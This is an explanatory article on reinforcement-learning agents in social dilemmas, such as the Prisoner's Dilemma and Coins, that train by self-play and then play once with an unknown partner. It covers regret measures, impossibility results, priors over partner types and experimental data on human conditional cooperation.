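# Training on a game many times, then playing it once with a stranger: agents for social dilemmas with unknown partners

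## The setting: unlimited practice, one play, an unknown partner

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents act in a shared environment and each learns by trial and error which behaviour earns it reward. Some of these environments are social dilemmas, games in which the players earn the most in total if both cooperate, but a player can gain by exploiting a partner who always cooperates. An agent for such a game will often face partners that its designers did not choose and cannot inspect. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) define this problem as one in which the agent may practise the game without limit and then plays it once with a partner it has never met.

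Business negotiation is an everyday example of this setting. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), AI agents already negotiate supplier contracts for companies. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent has rehearsed thousands of simulated deals and must now negotiate a single contract with an unfamiliar supplier's sales agent. The two must settle quantity, delivery date and price in about forty messages. If both are open about what their firms need, they can find a contract that is worth more to each of them, perhaps with a later delivery at a lower price. But an agent that hides its own limits while it learns the other's can take most of the gain for itself. The purchasing agent cannot tell in advance whether the sales agent will be open no matter what, exploit it no matter what, or be open only if the purchasing agent is.

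### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard small model of such a conflict. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each player's reward depends on both choices. In the table, the agent's reward comes first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

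The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are common in the literature, and the political scientist Robert Axelrod used them in his 1984 book on cooperation. The agent earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The same holds for the partner. If both defect for this reason, they get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

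When the same two players play many rounds and remember the earlier ones, each can make its cooperation depend on the other's. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects, then defects in every round after that. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move after a reward of 5 or 3 and switches after a reward of 1 or 0.

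All three rules depend only on the previous round. Five numbers describe any such rule: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For tit-for-tat, the probability is 1 in the first round and whenever the partner has just cooperated, and 0 whenever the partner has just defected.

### Games with states

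Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that choices to cooperate or defect stretch over time in most real dilemmas, so cooperativeness is a property of a whole way of behaving rather than of a single action. They studied it in Markov games, and most later work also uses Markov games.

A Markov game has four ingredients:

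- a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment;
- a set of actions for each player;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of every possible next state once both players have acted;
- a reward for each player at each step.

In Coins, a game that Lerer and Peysakhovich used, a red and a blue player move around a grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The state is the positions of the players and the coin, and the actions are steps on the grid. A coin adds 1 to the joint total if the player of its colour collects it, and subtracts 1 if the other player does. A single step counts as cooperation or defection only as part of a route to the player's own coin or the other player's.

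A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function, written V₁(s, π₁, π₂), is the reward player 1 can expect from state s onwards if player 1 follows policy π₁ and player 2 follows π₂. Some researchers give later rewards less weight, and others take the average per step. The Q function is the reward player 1 can expect if it takes a particular action now and then follows π₁.

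The difference between immediate reward and Q value matters because an action can increase the reward now and reduce later rewards by more. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten rounds left, against a tit-for-tat partner who is about to cooperate, an agent that cooperates in every round earns 30. If it defects now and cooperates from then on, it gets 5, then 0 when the partner retaliates, then 3 in each of the last eight rounds, for a total of 29. Defecting now therefore has an immediate reward 2 higher than cooperating, but a Q value 1 lower.

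A best response is the policy that earns a player the most against a given partner's policy. For example, a player does best by always defecting against a partner who always cooperates, but by continuing to cooperate against tit-for-tat in a long game with no known end. Two policies that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium.

Sources disagree slightly on whether two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, a second paper by Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), states that they are not, because the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate always. But a tit-for-tat player facing another one also cooperates always and earns exactly as much, so the pair is an equilibrium by the usual definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says. The pair fails a stricter test, which requires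 the policies to remain best responses after any possible history. If one player defected once by accident, the two would take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 per round, and the injured player would do better in a long game by not retaliating.

In these terms, Peysakhovich and Lerer call a pair of policies cooperative if it maximises the sum of the two players' values. The game is a social dilemma if a player whose partner follows a cooperative policy can always do better by abandoning its own cooperative policy. Peysakhovich and Lerer also require any cooperative policy of one player to work with any cooperative policy of the other. This sets aside the problem of coordination, where two strangers who both want to cooperate fail because each has settled on a different way of doing so, like drivers from countries that keep to different sides of the road.

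Agents usually learn their policies through self-play, training against copies of themselves or against agents that learn alongside them. Each agent plays the game many times and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward.

### What the agent knows and what it does not

During training, the agent can play the whole game millions of times, and its designers can put it in either player's position or change the rewards to see what behaviour results. Peysakhovich and Lerer, for instance, train one pair of policies in which each player pursues its own reward and another pair in which each also receives its partner's reward. At test time, the agent plays once with an unknown partner, and only the reward from that play counts.

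Before the single play, the agent has learned, at least approximately, where different actions lead and what they are worth to both sides under the policies it practised. During the play it sees the state and, in the simplest version, everything the partner does. In harder versions it sees less. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's game Fishery, for example, two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and neither can observe what the other catches.

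The agent does not know the partner's policy, how the partner came by it, or what the partner would do after a defection. It has had no trial match with this partner and has no record of the partner's dealings with others. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) use a version of this setup in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They give their agents no label that identifies the partner, so an agent has to infer whom it is playing from the moves alone.

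The partner may always cooperate (a pure cooperator), always pursue its own reward (a pure defector), or adjust its behaviour to how the agent treats it. Peysakhovich and Lerer want an agent that cooperates with the first, avoids exploitation by the second, and gives the third a reason to cooperate.

### One play can hold hundreds of moves

"Once" means one whole game, not one move. A play of Coins in Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments lasts about 500 steps on average, and Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma as a single play. The agent therefore has plenty of time to watch its partner and respond during the play.

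This separates the setting from a game with one move. In a one-move Prisoner's Dilemma, defection earns more against every possible partner, so knowing the partner's type would change nothing. Now suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the partner is either a pure defector or a tit-for-tat player. An agent that always defects earns 100 points against the defector and 104 against tit-for-tat. An agent that plays tit-for-tat earns 99 and 300. Playing tit-for-tat therefore risks 1 point for a possible gain of 196, and it scores higher on average if the chance of a tit-for-tat partner exceeds 1 in 197, or about half a percent.

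An argument called backward induction seems to rule out cooperation when both players know that round 100 is the last. Neither has any reason to cooperate in that round, since no later round remains in which to reward or punish. Both will therefore defect in round 100 whatever happens in round 99, which removes the reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first round. The argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a player believes there is some probability that the other plays tit-for-tat, the game has equilibria in which both defect only near the end. An agent that meets a stranger has this kind of doubt. But the game also has equilibria with a great deal of defection.

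A long play also lets the agent test its partner, but testing can lower the agent's score. The encyclopedia describes a sequence of three moves, starting with a defection, that can tell apart nine familiar strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Against grim trigger, that defection ends all cooperation, and the agent gets at most 104 points over 100 rounds instead of a possible 300. The computer scientist Jiawei Li, whose program won a later tournament modelled on Axelrod's, chose a gentler test. The program played tit-for-tat for six rounds, inferred the opponent's strategy from the replies, and then switched to the best response. Six rounds of tit-for-tat cannot distinguish a pure cooperator from a conditional one, because neither defects first. Li accepted this limitation, having guessed correctly that few pure cooperators would enter.

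### A series of games, and learning that continues

Much of the classical theory of cooperation concerns players who face each other repeatedly. Its best-known results, the folk theorems, show that the prospect of future punishment can sustain many different outcomes. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no fixed end, for any fraction between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate in that fraction of the rounds. These theorems show that cooperation is possible between players who have already settled into the right policies, but not how an agent should act with a partner whose policy it has yet to discover. Peysakhovich and Lerer similarly complain that researchers have mostly proved that equilibria exist in repeated matrix games (games given by a payoff table, like the one above) and have seldom built simple strategies that do well across many complex situations.

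One play can contain many rounds. Game theorists call 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma a repeated game, but here they count as one play if the two players do not meet again afterwards. If they played Coins twenty times in a row, an agent could cooperate through the whole first game, look at the final scores, and retaliate in the second. With only one play, any retaliation has to come before the game ends, so the agent must judge from the moves so far whether a partner walking towards the wrong coin means to take it.

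Agents also differ in whether they keep learning after deployment. Clifton and Riché draw this distinction explicitly in *Towards cooperation in learning games*. They count Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents among those that do all their learning beforehand, so only a threat of punishment prepared in advance sustains cooperation at deployment. Their own paper deals with agents that keep updating their policies while they interact. Each principal, the person or firm an agent acts for, chooses a learning algorithm, and the payoff is the long-run average reward.

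Clifton and Riché's agent tests at the end of each 20-step game whether its counterpart is still learning to cooperate, and if not, punishes it for one game. The agents gradually reduce the randomness in their choices over the first 3,000 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, or the first 30,000 of Coins. An agent that plays only once cannot work this way. It has no second game in which to apply what it concluded from the first, and it has far too few moves for the slow adjustment of a neural network's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its policy).

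An agent with fixed weights can still change its behaviour. Tit-for-tat never changes its rule, but it treats a defector and a cooperator differently from the second round on because the rule takes the partner's last move as an input. Weis and colleagues trained agents that take the whole history of play as input. They trained one such agent against randomly drawn partners, each described by five probabilities of the kind given above, and then tested it against specific fixed strategies. Within the 100 rounds, it moved to the best response against the strategy it faced.

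## Why a single play calls for a different strategy

The older methods for sustaining cooperation rely on the game being played again. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) uses a folk theorem to give a fast algorithm for games defined by a payoff table. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman) does the same for games with states.

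### No next game in which to retaliate

Munoz de Cote and Littman's algorithm first computes each player's security value, the most a player can guarantee itself against a hostile partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less. The algorithm then finds the joint behaviour that gives the worse-off player the largest gain over its security value. Here that is mutual cooperation, which gives each player a gain of 2. Finally, it adds a threat that if one player departs from this behaviour, the other will switch to an attack strategy that holds the offender to its security value.

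The players carry out the threat in later rounds, each of which is a complete game from the starting state to the end. Payoffs are averages over infinitely many such games, so punishing for any finite number of games doesn't lower the punisher's average payoff.

In a single play, the agent has to punish defection within the same game, which lowers its own score. A partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 2 points by defecting once against a cooperator. Each later round of mutual defection gives both players 2 points less than mutual cooperation would, so one round of punishment cancels the partner's gain and a second leaves the partner worse off than if it had cooperated. The agent also loses 4 points over those two rounds. If the partner defects in the last round, the agent cannot punish it.

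Lerer and Peysakhovich tried placing the threat of defection within the game itself. Their agent follows a cooperative policy until the partner takes an action that this policy would not have taken, then switches to permanent defection. In Coins, a player can often reach the same coin by several routes, so a harmless step can trigger this switch. In their tests, the agent behaved almost exactly like a pure defector.

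### No second attempt

An agent that could restart the game would try one way of playing, note the result and try another. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives a small example in which a wrong first move does permanent damage. Alice plays many rounds with Bob, and the table shows Alice's payoff in each round.

| | Bob plays b1 | Bob plays b2 | Bob plays b3 |
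|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays a1** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Alice plays a2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob follows one of two grim-trigger strategies, and Alice does not know which. In one, he plays b1 as long as Alice plays a1, but switches to b3 for good if she ever plays a2. In the other, he plays b2 as long as she plays a2, but switches to b3 for good if she ever plays a1.

If Alice knew which Bob she faced, she could earn 2 in every round. Suppose she doesn't know, so she starts with a1 with probability p and then stays with her choice. Her expected long-run average is 1 + p against the Bob who wants a1 and 2 − p against the Bob who wants a2. These add up to 3, so the most she can guarantee against both is 3/2, which she gets by tossing a fair coin to choose her first action. Over 100 rounds, she earns 200 points if she starts with the action Bob wants and 99 if she doesn't.

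Practice does not solve this problem. Alice could practice against both Bobs a million times and learn the best response to each, but she still would not know which one she was facing. It would help her to know the partner mix, which is the share of each type among possible partners. If nine Bobs in ten wanted a1, she could play a1 and expect an average of 1.9.

Loftin and Oliehoek concede that grim trigger may seem unrealistic between agents that want to cooperate. But they think a partner could plausibly fall back on a safe but inferior option when the other player's first moves are unexpected.

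### Measuring the loss

Learning theorists measure such losses as regret, which is what the best alternative strategy would have earned minus what the agent earned. External regret, the usual version, holds the partner's moves fixed, while policy regret accounts for how the partner would have responded to the alternative strategy.

Write aₜ and bₜ for the moves of the agent and the partner in round t, and G for the agent's payoff. Let π be the agent's strategy, φ the partner's, and e any alternative strategy from a chosen set. V is the total payoff that a pair of strategies produces. If each e simply repeats one action, the definitions are:

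- external regret = the maximum over e of the sum of G(e, bₜ) − G(aₜ, bₜ) over all rounds;
- policy regret = the maximum over e of V(e, φ) − V(π, φ).

Suppose Alice plays a1 for 100 rounds against the Bob who wants a2. Bob plays b2 once and b3 from then on. Against those same 100 moves, a2 would have earned her only 2 more points, so her external regret is 2. But if she had played a2 from the start, Bob would never have switched to b3, and she would have earned 200 points instead of 99. Her policy regret is therefore 101.

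*Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) proposes a criterion called disappointment, which extends policy regret by allowing the alternatives to be complete learning algorithms as well as fixed actions. One of its examples is a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, where the agent can compare its total with what it would have earned by always cooperating or always defecting. The paper's payoffs are one fifth of the 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, so the totals below are converted to the earlier scale.

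| Agent's behaviour | Points earned | External regret | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Always defects | 24 | 0 | 36 |

The cooperator's external regret is 40 because defecting against the same 20 cooperative moves would have earned 100 points, but tit-for-tat would not have made those moves against a defector. External regret ranks the agent that earned 24 points above the one that earned 60. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that when both players minimise external regret in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, their average play converges to mutual defection.

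Computing disappointment requires knowing how the partner would have answered moves the agent never made. A researcher with the partner's code can compute it after a test, but an agent facing a stranger cannot use it as a guide during play.

### What no agent can guarantee

Crandall also shows that no agent can be sure of low disappointment against an unknown partner. For example, a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma might cooperate for 100 rounds, then keep cooperating only if the agent's first 100 moves matched a secret sequence. An agent that knew the sequence could play it and then exploit the partner for the rest of a long game, but one guessing at random has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of matching it.

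Both this partner and grim trigger hold early moves against the agent for ever. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore ask whether forgiving partners would make learning possible. They call a partner open-ended if, whatever has happened so far, Alice's long-run average from committing to a given strategy is always the same. No mistake then does lasting harm. They prove that a guarantee is impossible even so. With payoffs between 0 and 1, for every N ≥ 3 there is a game with N actions per player in which, for any learning algorithm Alice may use, some open-ended partner leaves her with an average policy regret of at least

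½ · ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

where δ is a positive number that can be as small as one likes. The bound is about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

The proof uses a game with N actions that pays 1 if both players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Suppose Alice's algorithm eventually settles on one action. Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled, then matches only the action she was least likely to settle on. She will probably keep earning 1/N per round, although the action Bob matches would have earned her 1.

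If her algorithm never stops switching, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with her current action, plays at random for that long, and starts matching her only if she stays longer. She nearly always switches before he starts, even though any action would have earned her 1 per round if she had kept to it. For algorithms that may either settle or keep switching, Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two constructions, which gives the weaker bound above.

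This Bob knows Alice's algorithm and is designed only to defeat it, which is a strong assumption about a stranger. For algorithms that may either settle or keep switching, his strategy may not be computable. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm succeeds against every computable open-ended partner.

But an ordinary learning partner can cause a milder form of the same trouble. In fictitious play, a classic learning rule, a player best-responds to how often the other has chosen each action. Suppose Bob learns this way in the game with a1 and a2, and Alice plays a1 for 30 rounds. He will not switch to b2 until she has played a2 for 31 rounds. If she tries a2 for only 20 rounds, she earns nothing in them and may wrongly conclude that a2 is worthless.

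### When low regret is possible

The existing positive results all restrict how the partner's behaviour may depend on the past. Loftin and Oliehoek describe an existing algorithm that achieves zero policy regret in the long run if some fixed number of rounds is always enough to judge a strategy, regardless of earlier play. Fictitious play does not meet this condition because the number of rounds needed grows with the length of the earlier play.

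Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, consider an agent that plays a Markov game many times against an opponent who reacts to the agent's past policies. If the opponent remembers all of them, regret can grow in proportion to the number of games. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) instead assumes that the opponent uses a fixed rule to respond to only the agent's last m policies, so the response stops changing once the agent has kept the same policy for m games.

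Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that even this can leave too much to learn, because the agent may have to try each of its policies separately. In a game with 2 actions, 5 states and 10 steps, it has 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, about a million billion. They also assume that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies, and then obtain regret that grows only with the square root of the number of games.

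Liu and colleagues work with repeated policy regret, in which all players' strategies may change from round to round, including the alternative against which one judges the agent. They prove that the average regret cannot in general shrink to zero unless two conditions hold:

- the alternative strategy changes only slowly;
- the alternative and the opponents both have imperfect recall, so that they cannot react in arbitrarily different ways to every different history.

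Limiting a player's memory to one round doesn't stop earlier rounds from affecting its play, because the player can use its own moves to carry information forward. Grim trigger, for instance, needs to see only the previous round, since its own defection in that round shows that someone defected earlier. Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of the past to fade exponentially. Given the last L rounds, anything earlier may change the probability of an action only by a factor between 1 − γᴸ⁺¹ and 1/(1 − γᴸ⁺¹), for some γ below 1.

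This is a severe restriction in a social dilemma. One of their faster algorithms, which minimises a simplified form of the regret, needs γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. With L = 0, the condition limits how much history can affect the partner's behaviour. If a partner cooperates with probability 0.5 after one history, that probability must stay between about 0.44 and 0.56 after every other history. Tit-for-tat falls far outside this range because one move can switch it from certain cooperation to certain defection.

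Loftin and Oliehoek suggest narrowing the partner's possible strategies by assuming it is rational, instead of by limiting its memory. A rational Bob would adopt a conditional strategy only if he expected it to earn more than any simpler one. If he is certain that Alice will play a1, he has no reason to use grim trigger, because always playing b1 is simpler and earns the same. They leave the design of algorithms based on this idea to later work.

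These theorems concern long sequences, and their guarantees do not hold for a single play. Loftin and Oliehoek average over infinitely many rounds, so 30 wasted rounds do not change the average, but they are almost a third of a 100-round play. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's guarantees need many complete games. With 5 states, 10 steps, 2 actions per player and an opponent who responds only to the current policy, their bound drops below the largest possible regret only after about 58,000 games, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

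Alice's dilemma over her first move, however, still applies in full, and so do the losses from testing. Crandall ran four algorithms that chose among ready-made strategies in ten games against twelve kinds of partner. Against partners that learned by reinforcement, average disappointment rose quickly over the first 50 to 200 rounds, then slowly fell or levelled off. A play of 100 rounds could end before the agent had begun to benefit from its testing.

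The agent can prepare before the play. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, 2024) studies finitely repeated games with partners from a population whose members all learn rationally and cooperate well with one another. A newcomer may still fail to cooperate with them at the first meeting. But it can learn a strategy for dealing with them by watching them play each other, and Loftin proves upper and lower bounds on how many observations it needs.

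### What self-play learns

Self-play is the usual way to use unlimited practice, and it needs no information about future partners. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested it on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The game had a 0.05 probability of ending after each round, so it lasted 20 rounds on average. In each round, both players got 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained w and the cooperator lost 1.5w, where w varied between runs.

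Each agent saw only the previous round. The first round was treated as if both players had just cooperated, the most favourable starting point for cooperation. Agents could play tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay-lose-shift. Two agents then learned together by policy gradient, which makes actions more likely if they led to high reward.

The agents ended up defecting against each other, and they reliably learned to cooperate only when the reward for defecting was so low that the game was no longer a social dilemma. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that people learn to cooperate in laboratory games with similar parameters.

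They explain that constant defection often has the larger basin of attraction, meaning that more starting points lead to it. A likely reason is that early in training both agents act more or less at random, so neither's next move depends much on the other's last one. If the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a partner cooperates half the time regardless, defecting earns an average of 3 points per round and cooperating earns 1.5. Both agents can therefore learn to defect before either has learned to reward cooperation.

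Evolutionary models often give a more hopeful result, and Lerer and Peysakhovich explain the difference. A few tit-for-tat players can spread through a population of defectors, since they lose only one round to each defector and gain a great deal when they meet each other. An agent that trains with a single partner has no one else to meet. (Training against a mixed pool of partners is one proposed remedy.)

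Even the evolutionary result depends on which strategies are allowed. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) traced the success of cooperation in Axelrod's simulation to a restricted set of strategies, which left no equilibrium of pure defection. Nachbar's own simulations kept the equilibria of the finite game, and defectors eventually wiped out cooperation in them, though partial cooperation could flourish for a long time first.

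Even if a better training method reliably found a cooperative equilibrium, a stranger might not play the other half of it. In Alice's game, a1 with b1 and a2 with b2 are both equilibria. If Alice has learned to always play a1 and meets a Bob who has learned to always play b2, she earns nothing, even though both trained successfully. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is an equilibrium for both players to always defect, but a player who always defects against tit-for-tat gives up almost 200 points over 100 rounds. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore follow Axelrod in looking for a good strategy for one agent rather than an equilibrium.

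Tit-for-tat is such a strategy, but it is not a best response to itself in a play of known length. Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a player earns 300 points by cooperating throughout and 302 by defecting only in the last round.

### A known last round

If both players expect that last defection, backward induction rules out cooperation in every earlier round. This is why Liu and colleagues confine their equilibrium results to infinitely repeated games.

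*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that a small doubt about the partner can stop cooperation from unravelling. Suppose the agent believes its partner plays tit-for-tat with probability q and is otherwise selfish and rational. Subtracting 1 from each payoff and dividing by 2 simplifies the arithmetic. Mutual cooperation then gives 1, mutual defection 0, exploiting a cooperator 2, and being exploited −½. With n rounds left, the argument is as follows.

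1. If the selfish partner defects after the agent has cooperated, it gives itself away, because tit-for-tat would never do this. Both players then defect until the end and earn 0, so the partner gains at most 2 from this round onwards.
2. The agent can cooperate until the partner defects and then defect for good. This earns n against tit-for-tat and at least −½ against a selfish partner, so the agent can expect more than qn − ½. If the agent itself defected in the previous round, the corresponding minimum is q(n − 1) − 1.
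3. A selfish partner that imitates tit-for-tat always ends up within 2½ of the agent's payoff. It can therefore expect at least q(n − 1) − 3½.
4. If the partner cooperates now, it gets at least −½ in this round and q(n − 2) − 3½ afterwards, which makes q(n − 2) − 4. This is more than 2 whenever n is greater than 2 + 6/q.

A selfish partner will therefore imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 2 + 6/q rounds remain, which gives the agent a reason to cooperate too. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on q but not on the length of the game. If we also exclude any equilibrium that is worse for the players than another, neither player defects while more than 3 + 6/q rounds remain. The table shows how many rounds of mutual cooperation this guarantees at the start of a game.

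| Chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat | Guaranteed in 100 rounds | Guaranteed in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 397 |
| 5% | 0 | 877 |
| 10% | 37 | 937 |
| 50% | 85 | 985 |

In a 100-round play, the theorem guarantees some cooperation only if q exceeds about 6 percent. The true requirement may be lower, because the bounds are loose. Kreps and colleagues mention that if the partner is certain to play tit-for-tat, defection should occur only in the last round, yet their formula allows it in the last ten.

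The kind of doubt matters as well as its size. Kreps and colleagues also consider a player who suspects that the other simply enjoys mutual cooperation. This suspicion can sustain cooperation only if both players hold it, and even then defection throughout remains a possible equilibrium. Doubt about the length of the game can also help. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible.

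Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents cannot time a final defection in Coins. During training, each step has a small chance of ending the game, and the agents see the board but no clock. The tests have a fixed length, but only to make scores easier to compare.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model by Kreps and colleagues in the laboratory and found that it predicted people's behaviour well. If artificial partners reason in the same way, an agent will find it hard to tell their types apart. With q at 10 percent and 100 rounds to play, a selfish partner acts exactly like tit-for-tat for the first 38 rounds, so after those rounds of unbroken cooperation the agent's estimate is still the 10 percent it started with. A less far-sighted defector, such as one trained by self-play to grab every coin, reveals itself much sooner.

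## Describing the possible partners and scoring a strategy against each

To prepare an agent for strangers, its designer first needs to describe who they might be. The simplest description is a short list of types and the share of partners that belong to each. For example, a fraction c of the possible partners might be pure cooperators, a fraction d pure defectors and a fraction t tit-for-tat players, with c + d + t = 1. The agent's expected reward is then the average of its rewards against each type, weighted by the types' shares.

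A short list of possible partners is easy to calculate with, but it can hide important differences between them. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger behave identically towards an agent that always cooperates or always defects. They differ only if the agent defects and then goes back to cooperating, because tit-for-tat then cooperates again and grim trigger never does. A designer who lists only tit-for-tat will underestimate the risk of defecting once as a test.

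### Five probabilities instead of a list

A continuous family of partners can replace the list. Each partner is defined by its own five cooperation probabilities, as tit-for-tat is. The table gives these probabilities for six familiar strategies.

| Partner | First round | Both cooperated | Only the agent defected | Only the partner defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
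| Pure defector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Values between 0 and 1 give partners between these. For instance, a partner with the numbers 1, 1, ⅓, 1 and ⅓ plays like tit-for-tat but still cooperates a third of the time after the agent defects.

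The designer still has to decide how common each combination is. If every number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a partner is as likely to respond badly to cooperation as to respond well. On average, partners then cooperate half the time whether the agent always cooperates or always defects, so always defecting earns twice as much as always cooperating. Only about one partner in 100,000 would have all five numbers within 0.1 of tit-for-tat's.

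Some partners fall outside this family. The five numbers stay the same in every round, so they cannot describe a partner who cooperates for eight rounds and defects in the last two. They also cannot describe one who retaliates only after two defections in a row. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) analyse strategies that react to the opponent's last n moves and find that some can sustain full cooperation even against an opponent with a longer memory. A strategy that remembers both players' moves takes 21 numbers to describe if it remembers two rounds and 85 if it remembers three. In a game like Coins, where a single step rarely counts as cooperation or defection, the columns of the table have no clear meaning.

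### A prior over types

The economist John Harsanyi developed a general framework for such problems in the late 1960s. In a Bayesian game, each player has a type that it knows and the others do not. A probability distribution called the prior gives the chance of each type before play begins. If type θ has prior probability p(θ) and follows policy φ_θ, an agent with policy π can expect

U(π) = Σ p(θ) · V(π, φ_θ)

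where V is the agent's total reward against that type and the sum runs over all types. The short list and the five-number family both fit this formula, with an integral in place of the sum for the continuous family.

A type in Harsanyi's sense can be a set of preferences and beliefs from which the player works out what to do, rather than a fixed policy. The selfish partner in the model by Kreps and colleagues is an example. It imitates tit-for-tat until near the end of the game, so a designer who lists it as a pure defector will predict its behaviour wrongly in most rounds.

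Predicting what such a partner will do requires a further assumption, usually that both players start from the same prior and know this about each other. This assumption is not absurd for people. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2021) found that laboratory subjects' beliefs about the other player's actions were generally accurate. Subjects were only slightly too pessimistic early in games with no fixed end, and slightly too optimistic late in games with a fixed end. Two AI agents from different developers may share much less experience than people do.

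The formula also doesn't specify how to choose the prior. A careless choice can be impossible to correct during play, because a type that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the partner does.

### Partners who learn

If a partner is itself a learner, its type depends partly on whom it has played. Lerer and Peysakhovich showed this in the game Coins by giving one player a fixed policy and training a selfish newcomer against it. When the fixed player always cooperated, the newcomer learned to exploit it. When the fixed player took every coin it could reach, the newcomer also learned to take every coin, but much more slowly, because the fixed player usually got to the coins first.

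To predict a partner that learns, the designer has to assume something about its learning rule as well as its starting policy. One play is too short for much learning, so learning matters more between plays, when it can gradually change the mix of partners. A mix measured last year may therefore be out of date.

### How common the types are among people

The best data on shares come from experiments with people. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr studied 44 students at the University of Zurich in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), using a public goods game, which is a social dilemma for groups. Four players each had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the giver got back only 0.4.

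Each student filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A random draw selected one member of each group to contribute according to their table, and the other three each gave an amount they had chosen separately. The students knew they would play only once, so none could hope to be repaid later for generosity.

Their tables fell into a few patterns:

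- 22 students gave more when the others gave more;
- 13 gave nothing, whatever the others did;
- 6 roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less and less;
- 1 always gave a single token;
- 2 followed no clear pattern.

Half of the students were conditional cooperators, and hardly anyone was a pure cooperator. Most of the conditional cooperators contributed somewhat less than the others did, and only four matched them exactly. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this self-serving bias helps explain why contributions usually decline in repeated games of this kind.

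Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, reviewed 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. They tightened the definitions of the types, which earlier studies had applied inconsistently, and still found the same broad pattern. Conditional cooperation was the most common type, free-riding was frequent, and unconditional cooperation above the minimum was very rare. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports that the average share of conditional cooperators in their review was 62 percent.

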